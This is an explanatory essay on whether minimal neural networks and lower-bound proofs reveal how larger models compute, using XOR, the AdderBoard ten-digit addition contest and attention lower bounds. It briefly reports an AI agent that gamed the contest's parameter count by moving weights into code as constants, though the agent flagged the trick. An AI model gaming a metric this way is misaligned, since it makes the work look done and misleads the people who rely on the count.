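# Minimal networks and lower-bound proofs as evidence about learned algorithms

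## The step from a small network to a large one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically from examples. The people who run the training can therefore read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out, and the work is slow in models with billions of weights.

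Some researchers pick a task with an exact definition, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and look for the smallest network that can do it. Others prove that no network below a certain size can. A patient person can follow a few dozen weights from input to output with pencil and paper, so studying the small network would be an easier way to understand large models if they did the task the same way. But studying the small network alone can't show whether they do.

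### Networks, training and transformers

The basic part of a network is the unit. In the definition that Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products along with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, output = f(z)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. An older choice is the threshold, which gives 1 if z is above 0 and 0 otherwise. A feedforward network stacks units in layers with no loops, and the units between the input and the output are its hidden units. The network's parameters are its weights and biases.

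Training usually begins with random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula scores how wrong its outputs are. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error. Each weight moves a little in that direction, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The final weights depend on the data, the random start and settings the researchers choose beforehand (hyperparameters), such as the step size.

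A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to combine the new symbol with its hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the earlier symbols. Recurrent networks dominated work on sequences before the transformer, according to Ontario Tech University's *Foundations of Transformer-Based Language Modeling* (2026).

The transformer is now the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin 2025). It first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single digits. Each token becomes a list of numbers, whose length is the embedding dimension. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, one or more attention heads give each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Each head computes the weights afresh for every input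 by scoring how relevant each position is to the one being updated. The feedforward part is a small network with its own hidden layer, and it processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's existing list. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a score for each possible next token.

A recurrent network takes more steps on a longer input, while a transformer uses the same number of layers for any input length and processes all the positions in a layer at once. Several of the proofs about what small transformers can and cannot do depend on this difference.

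Numerical precision, the number of binary digits the computer keeps for each value, also matters. With unlimited precision, a single weight could hold an entire book in its decimal places, so the number of weights would be a very poor measure of a network's size. In *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of early neural networks, Minsky and Papert (1969) complained that earlier researchers had paid little attention to how large the weights must be. In some of their cases, storing the weights takes more information than storing the whole class of figures the network is meant to recognize.

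### XOR, the smallest example

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert's book with the proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Two years before the book, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Papert wrote out the inequalities for the opposite function, which gives 1 when the two bits agree.

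For XOR itself the argument takes four lines. Suppose a unit gives 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. Then the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- input 00, answer 0: b ≤ 0
- input 10, answer 1: w₁ + b > 0
- input 01, answer 1: w₂ + b > 0
- input 11, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

The conditions for 10 and 01 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while those for 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b satisfies all four. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit can only divide the square with one straight line. No such line has 10 and 01 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other.

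Two hidden ReLU units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give these weights, which they take from an earlier textbook:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer gives inputs 01 and 10 the same pair of values, (1, 0), so a straight line can then separate them from 00 and 11.

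Two hidden units are the minimum for XOR if the inputs reach the output only through the hidden layer. With one hidden unit, the output can only rise or only fall as that unit's weighted sum rises, so the network can only separate the inputs with a single line. If the inputs also connect directly to the output, one hidden unit is enough: y = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A claim that no smaller network can do a task is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the type of network and the measure of size.

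Minsky and Papert wrote that there is little to say about perceptrons in general, and they proved their theorems for restricted families. A perceptron, in their sense, takes a weighted vote among many simple tests of the input. One result of their 1967 paper extends the XOR case to parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones in a bit string is odd or even. It shows that any perceptron that computes parity needs at least one test that depends on every input bit. The XOR proof does not apply to networks with even one hidden layer, but readers often took their book as a verdict on all neural networks.

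### Mechanisms and how to test for them

The XOR network computes its answer in steps that a person can state: it counts the ones, then cancels the count if it reached two. Such a sequence of internal steps is a mechanism, or a learned algorithm if training produced it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes training as finding parameters that implement "neural algorithms". According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a full explanation identifies both the algorithm and where in the network each of its steps happens. In the XOR network, h₁ holds the count and h₂ signals that both bits are 1.

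That description is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. With h₂ set to zero, the XOR network still answers 00, 01 and 10 correctly but outputs 2 on 11, as expected if h₂ cancels the count when both bits are 1.

The other main test, called activation patching or an interchange intervention, copies internal values from one run into another. When the XOR network runs on 10, h₁ is 1. Pasting that value into a run on 00 changes the output from 0 to 1, which is what the counting algorithm would give if someone changed its count from zero to one. In a language model, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, a researcher might run "the capital of France is" with some internal values pasted in from "the capital of Italy is", and see which of them change the answer from "Paris" to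 "Rome". The test misses components that do the same work in both runs, such as those that determine that the answer is a city.

Both tests can mislead, because they may put the network in a state that no real input produces. The ablation above does this, since no input gives both h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.

### Two senses of "contain"

A model can contain something in two senses. It *contains the information* if someone can recover a quantity from its internal state or behaviour. It *contains the mechanism* if interventions show that it computes its answer through the steps in question.

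A second XOR network makes the difference plain. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃

The first of these units is 1 only on input 10, and the second only on input 01, so in effect the network has a list of the two inputs whose answer is 1. The third unit holds the exact count of ones on every input, but its output weight is zero, so ablating it or replacing its value with one from another run never changes the answer. The network therefore contains the count but doesn't use it to compute the answer, as the earlier network did.

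Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal values. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on values with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to suggest hypotheses for interventions to test. A powerful probe is even less informative because it can compute the quantity itself. For example, a probe with two hidden units can compute XOR from the two raw input bits, so showing that values contain the information often reveals very little about what the network has computed.

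### The argument in five premises

Going from "this small network does the task" to "larger models do it this way" takes more than one step. With M standing for the mechanism in the small network, the full argument runs:

1. Sufficiency: some network of a stated type and size does the task, and does it by M.
2. Lower bound: no network of that type below that size does the task.
3. Uniqueness: every network of that minimal size that does the task uses M, apart from harmless relabelling such as listing the hidden units in another order.
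4. Learnability: ordinary training from random initial weights reaches a network that uses M.
5. Transfer: a mechanism found in a minimal network also occurs in larger networks that do the same task.

The conclusion is that larger models which do the task contain M, in the sense of containing the mechanism.

A construction proves sufficiency. For the first XOR network, anyone can complete the proof by checking the table. An impossibility proof establishes the lower bound. Together they show that the network is minimal, but neither establishes the other three premises.

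Even for XOR, the minimal network is not unique. Without its idle third unit, the list-keeping network has two hidden units, as few as the network that counts. The mechanism of even a single trained network can be uncertain. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of one small XOR network, all of which passed the field's tests.

The existence of good weights does not show that a network can learn them. Minsky and Papert made this point against enthusiasts who cited a theorem that a perceptron's learning rule will eventually find correct weights if any exist. They replied that trying every possible setting in turn would also eventually find them, and that what matters is how fast the machine learns. A small network is evidence for learnability at that size if a researcher found its weights by training, but not if someone worked them out by hand.

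Most of the difficulty lies in applying the result to larger models. A lower bound is a fact about networks below a certain size, and the larger models of interest are all above it. They can use M, since a big network can contain a copy of the small one with the remaining weights set to zero, but the bound doesn't show that they must or usually do. For example, a network can compute the parity of 20 bits by counting the ones, using 20 hidden ReLU units in one layer. A network that instead stores a list of every input with an odd number of ones needs 524,288 units. A tight limit on size rules out the list, which is a decent reason to expect small networks to be orderly inside. Without that limit, a network could use the count, the list, or any number of mixtures of the two.

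Some impossibility proofs go beyond a minimum unit count and show that every network that solves a task, whatever its size, must represent certain inputs with different internal states. Such a result applies to large models directly, without the transfer premise. But it usually shows only that the model contains some information and doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Who hopes for the inference and who doubts it

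The best-known statement of this hope covers more than transfer from small networks to large ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a small part of a network with the connections inside it. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. If the strongest form of the claim held, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and look for the same entries in every vision model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those stop changing every year. A catalogue of small mechanisms found in minimal networks is likewise much more useful if the same mechanisms also appear in large models.

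*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference for doubts about generalizing from a small network to a large one. It found that small changes to hyperparameters or initial weights can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same simple task. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a field which limits itself to toy models may develop methods that fail on the systems people care about. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports compact circuits that pairs of large vision models share, while *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that language models from different families use different internal mechanisms to compare numbers.

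Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of a mechanism should include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) responds to Zhong and colleagues by arguing that their different algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. A less detailed description of M makes uniqueness and transfer easier to satisfy, but the small network then reveals less about the steps inside a large one.

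## Showing that a small network is enough: ten-digit addition

Producing a network that works is enough to prove sufficiency, the first of the five premises. A 2026 contest called AdderBoard has produced dozens that add two ten-digit numbers. It began when the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt, asking for the smallest transformer that could do this with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code built one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex built one with 1,644. He then invited everyone else to build a smaller one.

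### The rules and the records

An entry must correctly add at least 99% of a test set made up of 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten extreme cases, such as very long carries. It must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, with each new digit becoming part of the input for the next. The code around the network must be generic enough to run any other transformer. The rules forbid code that pairs up the digits or keeps track of the carry, because the network must do this itself.

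The board has two categories. For hand-coded entries, people or their AI assistants calculate the weights. For trained entries, a general-purpose learning algorithm has to find the weights from examples, so only these entries are evidence that a network of that size can learn addition.

The hand-coded list runs from 197 parameters down to 10, and the trained list from 6,080 down to 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters. A hand-coded adder from October 2026 has five parameters. According to *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an AI agent designed it in eight minutes for about a dollar. Ganesan gives the previous record as ten, or six if a disputed entry counts.

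The 99% threshold is too loose for a proof of sufficiency. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu calculated that a network could use only three neighbouring columns of digits for each digit of the answer and still be right 99.5% of the time, failing only when a carry travels through several columns in a row. That figure seems to be the rate for single digits. A ten-digit sum has eight places where the failure can happen, so the network would get roughly 4% of whole sums wrong and miss the threshold. A network with a four-column window would get about 99.7% of whole sums right and meet the threshold, even though it would fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1.

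A network that passes 10,000 random tests could plausibly still be wrong on 0.03% of the 10²⁰ possible pairs, which is 30 quadrillion sums. Hand-coded networks have an advantage because a person can follow the arithmetic and check that it works for every input.

### An adder that never carries

In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a programmer who goes by alexlitz describes their 36-parameter entry, one of the easiest to follow. If the numbers had two digits instead of ten, the network would read "27+15=" and have to write 042.

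The network first gives each digit its place value. An attention head in the first layer attends from each position to the most recent marker (the start of the input, the plus sign or the equals sign). It uses the standard ALiBi method, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Since attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, a slope of ln 10 makes the weight ten times smaller with every step away from the marker. The 2 in 27 therefore gets a scale of 10 and the 7 gets a scale of 1. The scale starts again after the plus sign, so the 1 in 15 gets 10 and the 5 gets 1. Digits in the same column now have the same scale, and the design needs no other alignment. The feedforward part multiplies each digit by its scale to give 20, 7, 10 and 5.

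Ordinary attention would spoil this step. It divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

If only one marker matters, its weight stays at 1 however far away it is. The design uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

It also lowers all the scores by 30, which makes the sum in the denominator negligible. The denominator therefore stays very close to 1, and the weights fall off as powers of ten.

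A head in the second layer gives equal weight to every position so far, so it produces an average, but the network needs the sum, 42. The same head also averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/n, where n is the number of positions so far. The network multiplies the candidate digits by 1/n, so comparing them with the average is equivalent to comparing the original digits with the sum.

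To choose a digit d for the column with place value p, the network looks for the smallest value of

|remainder − (d + ½)·p|

For the hundreds, the remainder is 42. The digit 0 gives |42 − 50| = 8 and the digit 1 gives |42 − 150| = 108, so the network writes 0. For the tens, 3 gives 7, 4 gives 3 and 5 gives 13, so it writes 4. The network subtracts the answer's digits from the running total, which leaves 42 − 40 = 2 for the units. In this last column, 1 and 2 tie at 0.5, so the design has to round up to get 2.

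The 7 and the 5 make 12, so someone adding by hand would carry a 1. No step of this network detects a carry, because the total of 42 already includes it. But for ten-digit inputs, a single internal value has to hold up to eleven decimal digits, and the usual 32-bit numbers hold only about seven, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. alexlitz doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large outputs would make training unstable and partly because hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

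### The same sum in five parameters

Ganesan's five-parameter network computes carries. It has one layer with two attention heads, and it reads and writes numbers with the units digit first. Its positional encoding repeats every eleven positions, so the two digits in a column get the same code. One head averages the current pair of digits. The other attends to the previous column, including the answer digit the network has already written.

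Let s be the sum of the two input digits in the previous column and o the digit written below them. If the column didn't overflow, o equals s, or s + 1 if a carry came in, so s − o is 0 or −1. If it did overflow, o is ten lower, so s − o is 10 or 9. The second head outputs (s − o)/3, and a gate with its threshold at 1.5 turns this into a carry of 0 or 1.

For 27 + 15, the steps are:

| Column | Digits | s − o in the previous column | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
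|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 2 and 1 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To turn a total of 12 into the digit 2, the network places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. A total of 12 corresponds to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the angle of the digit 2. In symbols, the score for digit k is

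cos(ω(a + b + carry − k)), with ω = 2π/10

and it is highest when k is the last digit of a + b + carry. The five parameters are ω, the sharpness of the attention, the sharpness of the gate, the gate's threshold and a factor of 2 that turns the average of a pair into its sum.

The argument about s − o holds in every column of every sum, so it covers all 10²⁰ pairs, apart from rounding errors and the small amount of attention that goes to the wrong digits. This is much closer to a proof of sufficiency than a test score is. But the two designs do the same task by quite different steps, as the two XOR networks did.

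### What training found

Zarechnev trained MicroAdder from random weights in about five minutes on one graphics processor. It has one layer, one attention head and two hidden units, and it represents each token with five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. It also takes the units digit first.

*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains an earlier version with ten more parameters. The network represents the ten digits as points on an arc of a circle, with larger digits higher up. The attention head finds the two digits of a column using position alone and gives each about half its weight. This averages their points, and the height of the average indicates the digits' sum. The two hidden units then detect whether that sum reaches ten. The network scores the possible answers by comparing the result with the ten points on the arc.

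In the 67-parameter version, Zarechnev noticed that the feedforward part's corrections lay almost entirely in the directions that matter for the output. The network already used one matrix both to turn digits into the values that attention averages and to turn the final result into an answer. He reused that matrix to write the feedforward corrections, which removed a separate ten-parameter matrix, and retrained the network.

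The new network solves the task differently. Both versions rescale the five numbers with a shared set of weights. In the 67-parameter version, the largest weight, 6.57, is on one of the two digit coordinates, and the other digit coordinate has a weight of only 0.40. In the 57-parameter version, the largest is 14.92, on a position coordinate that rises steadily along the number, and the other four are all between 3 and 4. Zarechnev also reports that the smaller network passes carries along through the answer digits it has already written, as Ganesan's network does, whereas the larger one looks ahead at the input digits.

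His account isn't entirely consistent, because he also writes that a one-layer network cannot chain carries through its earlier outputs. Ganesan's design shows that it can when the units digit comes first. The two trained versions also started from different random seeds, so the shared matrix may not be the only reason they differ. One test of the claim about carries would be to change a digit the network has just written and check whether the next carry changes.

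The training recipe strongly affected whether a network learned to add. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev used sums that carry a lot for 80% of the early training examples, then phased them out on a fixed schedule. About one random seed in ten had produced a working 75-parameter network under his previous recipe, whereas all three seeds he tried with 74 parameters worked under the new one. Networks typically got almost no complete answers right for the first 20,000 steps or more, then passed 90% accuracy within a few thousand steps. Stopping too early would therefore have made a large enough network look too small.

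Zarechnev compared his 57-parameter network with hand-coded adders of 36 to 40 parameters and estimated that learning the solution takes 1.43 times as many parameters as coding it by hand. He attributed the extra parameters to such things as normalization weights and less abrupt carry thresholds. The ratio would be more than eleven if he had compared his network with Ganesan's, which has five parameters. We can't infer much about learning in general from either ratio, because the networks differ in design as well as in how people found their weights.

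Much larger networks can also represent solutions that training doesn't find. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition circuit into the weights of two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The circuit works out which columns generate a carry and which would pass one on. The agent produced ten such circuits in separate sessions, and all of them added correctly in every test up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material, the larger model was less accurate on longer numbers.

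### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts each weight once, however many times the network uses it, and MicroAdder relies heavily on this rule. Counting its shared matrices and normalization weights once per use would raise its total from 57 to about 100.

The parameter count includes learned positional encodings but not fixed ones. The 74-parameter MicroAdder learned four numbers that set its positions, including a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17. Zarechnev later fixed these two at 3.5 and 0.15 and the other two at zero, which lowered the count by four. The network still uses a radius and a slope, but the total no longer includes them. In a rival contest on the same task, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, frozen weights and most stored tables of numbers also count.

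alexlitz gives several totals for the 36-parameter design and close variants of it. The code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a version with nine parameters, which alexlitz admits is pushing the rules.

| What counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every nonzero weight | 95 |
| The same, without weights that only copy a value | 36 |
| A variant that reuses the digit embeddings for the candidate digits | 28 |
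| A variant with a different positional method in some heads | about 22 |
| That variant, without its embeddings | about 12 |
| Distinct numbers only, with the list 0 to 9 free | 9 |

An AI agent in Ganesan's project was asked to beat the existing adders. In two and a half minutes, it produced a "one-parameter" network by moving four of the five weights into the program code as constants. The agent warned that a reviewer might object, and Ganesan's stricter counter still counted five parameters.

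These parameter totals don't reflect numerical precision, although the 36-parameter design depends on 64-bit numbers. They also don't reflect the choice of digit order. If the units come first, a network can finish each column before it moves to the next. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer may depend on the last digits of the inputs, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, so the network has to process every column before it writes the first digit.

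The type of network matters at least as much. Liu guesses that a recurrent network could add with fewer than ten parameters, since it would probably need only one unit for the current digit and one for the carry. His trained adder has 181 parameters. It uses fixed-width windows instead of attention, so AdderBoard's rules would exclude it.

### Why a record is not a minimum

Under any one set of counting rules, a record is an upper bound on the minimum network size. It gives no lower bound, because a smaller, undiscovered network may exist.

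People working on the contest have sometimes treated their results as lower limits. Zarechnev called 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor" because three hand-coded adders had reached it. Those adders prove that this many parameters are enough, but not that fewer would fail, and seven entries on the board have fewer than 36. Papailiopoulos's notes on the contest mention a "parameter cliff" at about 800 parameters, where several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply. Seventeen trained entries on the board have fewer parameters than that. The drop occurred with the designs and recipes those researchers used, and others avoided it by changing them.

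A claim about MicroAdder's hidden units has a similar problem. With one hidden unit instead of two, the network got only 60% of tokens right, and Zarechnev concluded that detecting carries "genuinely requires two hidden dimensions". But training can fail even when suitable weights exist, and several failures in his own experiments disappeared later. For example, restricting attention's output matrix to the product of one column and one row left a 170-parameter version with only 0.08% accuracy. The same restriction worked at 74, 67 and 57 parameters, after other parts of the design had changed.

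There are also reasons to think that one hidden unit might be enough. Ganesan's network detects carries with a single gate, although its design is different. Some values also bypass MicroAdder's hidden units and reach its output directly, and with a direct connection of that kind, one hidden unit was enough for XOR. One unit may still be too few for MicroAdder's exact design, but proving that would take an argument that covers every possible setting of the weights, as the four inequalities did for the single threshold unit.

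## Proving that a smaller network cannot do the task

Researchers usually prove a lower bound by picking a resource that is limited in every network of the given type, such as the amount of information that can reach one position, and showing that the task needs more of it. They can't check the settings of the weights one by one, because there are infinitely many.

### One layer and the induction task

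In the induction task, a network has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Formally, for position i in a string σ₁…σₙ, let j be the largest number below i with σⱼ = σᵢ. The correct output is σⱼ₊₁, or a "none" symbol if no such j exists. In the string "bana", the final a has an earlier match at position 2, which is followed by n, so the correct output at the last position is n. Language models often contain attention heads, called induction heads, that do this.

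Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if its size grows with the length of the input. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision is right on every string of length n over a three-symbol alphabet, then h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows as log n.

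The proof uses a two-player game called INDEX. Alice has k bits, f₁…f_k. Bob has a number i\* between 1 and k and must name the bit f_{i\*}. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob cannot reply.

Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she must send at least k bits. A shorter message can't take 2ᵏ different values, so at least two of her possible bit strings would produce the same message. If Bob's number points to a place where those two strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

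Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to play the game by writing a string of n = 2k + 1 symbols together:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Alice fills in her bits. Bob sets e_{i\*} to "?" and every other e to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the string is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The final "?" appears once earlier, where it is followed by 0, Alice's second bit. The correct output at the last position is always the bit Bob wants.

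Neither player can run the network alone, because each knows only part of the string. But an attention head computes a weighted average, which they can split between them. At the last position, a head outputs

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Here A is the weighted sum of the values at Alice's positions, and Z_A is the sum of the weights there. B and Z_B are the same sums for all the other positions. The weight at each position depends only on the symbol there, the last symbol, and the positions of those two symbols. Since the last symbol is always "?", Alice can compute A and Z_A without knowing i\*.

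For each head, she sends Bob the m numbers in A/Z_A and log Z_A, each rounded to 3p binary places. Sanford and colleagues show that Bob can then calculate the head's output to within 2⁻ᵖ, which is accurate enough for a network with p bits of precision. He does this for every head and reads off the answer.

Alice's message therefore takes at most C·h·m·p bits, for some constant C. It must also have at least k bits, so

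h·m·p ≥ k/C = (n − 1)/(2C)

Bob may apply any function to the heads' outputs, so adding a feedforward part after the attention doesn't help, however large it is. A second layer helps because, after the first layer, the values at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's symbols, so she can no longer calculate her part of the sum in advance.

The proof also depends on where the question stands in the input. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, studied a task in which the network reads n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. If i comes last, one attention layer with a fixed number of parameters is enough, because the last position can attend directly to position i. Alice's weights would now depend on i, which she doesn't know. If i comes first and the input ends with a fixed marker, a transformer needs two small layers, even with unlimited precision. (A layer counts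 as small if its number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of n.)

The reverse is true for recurrent networks. One small layer is enough if i comes first, since the network can keep i in its hidden state until it reaches the i-th bit. If i comes last, no fixed number of small layers is enough, because the hidden state would have to store all n bits before the network reads i.

### The bound at practical sizes

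A layer with 8 heads, dimension 64 and 16 bits of precision has a product of 8,192. This is well above an input length of 1,000, so the theorem doesn't rule the layer out. The proof allows a closer estimate. Alice sends 65 numbers for each of the 8 heads, each with 48 binary places, for a total of 24,960 bits. At an input length of 1,000, she has only about 500 bits to convey. A contradiction arises only when she has more than 24,960 bits to convey, which takes an input of about 50,000 tokens. The true threshold is somewhat higher because her numbers also have digits before the binary point.

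Suppose that someone trains this layer on the induction task at length 1,000 and it fails. Sanford and colleagues mention experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on a version of this task and two-layer ones were not. The theorem doesn't explain the failure at length 1,000, because it doesn't rule out a solution at that size. Suitable weights may exist that training didn't find, or there may be none, for a reason that the proof doesn't capture.

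The second possibility is serious because proofs of this kind allow for a more capable network than the real one. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, point out that the players in such games may encode their messages however they like. An attention head can only pass on weighted sums, which are a poor way to pack many separate facts into a few numbers. The network's true limit may therefore be far below the one in the theorem.

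Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained networks on the indexing task with inputs of up to 64 bits. At 64 bits, one-layer transformers consistently failed when the index came first. With a suitable positional encoding, designs for which a small solution exists learned the task perfectly in all but 2 of 160 runs. The theorem describes how the required network size grows with input length and gives no threshold at 64 bits, so it can't explain the one-layer failures on its own. Still, the match between the theorem and the experiments is decent evidence that the bottleneck can matter at short lengths too.

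*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) adapts the INDEX argument to a network that searches a graph, and describes the product in the theorem, heads × dimension × precision, as the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position. This differs from the parameter count, because a network can reuse a few parameters to deliver many bits, or have a huge number of parameters and deliver few. So a bound of this kind can't settle whether Ganesan's five-parameter adder is the smallest possible.

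### Counting heads with parity

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves a bound with no hidden constant for a single attention layer without a feedforward part. The layer's input is a string of bits followed by a "?" token, and a weighted sum of the heads' outputs at the "?" determines the answer. With k heads, the layer can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, whatever its dimension and precision.

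The smallest case is one head and two bits. The sum that decides the answer is a fraction, s/d, where d is the total of the attention weights. The answer is 1 if the fraction is negative and 0 otherwise. Since d is always positive, only the sign of s matters. Each position contributes its own term to s, so

s(x₁, x₂) = q + a(x₁) + b(x₂)

where q comes from the "?" token, a(x₁) from the first bit and b(x₂) from the second. The embeddings can be as long and as precise as anyone likes, but they affect s only through the five numbers q, a(0), a(1), b(0) and b(1).

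To compute parity, s must be at least 0 on inputs 00 and 11, and below 0 on 01 and 10. But

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = 2q + a(0) + a(1) + b(0) + b(1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

The left side would have to be at least 0 and the right side below 0, which is impossible. Nearly the same argument shows that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Dividing by the total weight never changes the sign, even though it makes attention look more powerful than a threshold unit.

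With k heads, the deciding sum has k fractions. Multiplying it by all k denominators leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a sum of products. Each product has k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. If there are k + 1 bits, every product is therefore independent of at least one of them.

We can add up the result over all possible inputs, with a plus sign if the number of ones is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Flipping a bit that a product ignores leaves the product unchanged but reverses its sign in the total, so the two cases cancel. Every product cancels this way, so the total is 0. But if the layer computed parity, every input would contribute at least 0 and every odd input more than 0, so the total would be positive, which is a contradiction.

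Rajaraman and colleagues also give a construction showing that k heads are enough for k bits. For two bits, let t be the number of ones. The first head gives each 0 a weight of 0.5 and each 1 a weight of 1.5, so its weights add up to t + 1. The second uses weights of 1 and 2, which add up to t + 2. With suitable output values, and ignoring a negligible weight on the "?", the deciding sum is

1 + 3.75/(t + 1) − 8.75/(t + 2)

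| Ones in the input (t) | Deciding sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.042 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Extra dimensions can't replace a head. If k heads can do a task with a yes-or-no answer, a dimension of 2k + 1 is enough. The same cancellation argument applies to a harder version of the induction task, in which the network must do several lookups in a row, each starting from the previous result. With k + 1 lookups, a single attention-only layer needs at least k + 1 heads. For the ordinary task, which has one lookup, this lower bound is only one head, so the INDEX bound is much more informative.

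The parity result depends heavily on the network having no feedforward part. One head can average 20 bits, which gives the number of ones divided by 20, and a feedforward part with 20 hidden ReLU units can turn that into the parity, so only one head is needed instead of 20. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) gives the exact trade-off for heads that ignore position and a final step that is a polynomial. The number of heads times the degree of the polynomial must be at least n, the number of bits, and any combination that reaches n is enough. For 20 bits, this could be 20 heads with a linear final step or 4 heads with a polynomial of degree 5. For heads that can use position, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) had earlier proved that the product must be at least n/4.

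A one-layer transformer with a feedforward part of fixed size cannot compute parity at every input length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves this by counting how many single-bit changes to an input would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits the average is n, because every single-bit change flips the answer. For any fixed one-layer transformer the average grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, so the transformer must fail on long enough inputs. Two layers can compute parity at every length, but the known two-layer designs need unusual features, such as positional encodings that depend on the length of the input. A four-layer design in the same paper uses ordinary attention and needs none of these features.

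### Composing functions through several layers

Several of these proofs concern a task called function composition. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a prompt contains one list of facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and another such as "Helen is a doctor". The question is what John's mother does for a living. With n people in each list, they proved that one layer with H heads, dimension d and p bits of precision can't always answer correctly if

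H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For the layer from before, with 8 heads, dimension 64 and 16 bits, the left side of the bound is 8,320, so the layer must make mistakes once there are 855 or more people. The theorem also shows that when the facts and the question are random, the error rate for 1,000 people is at least 5.5%. Most lower bounds show only that a network is wrong on some input, so the network could still have near-perfect accuracy on a test set.

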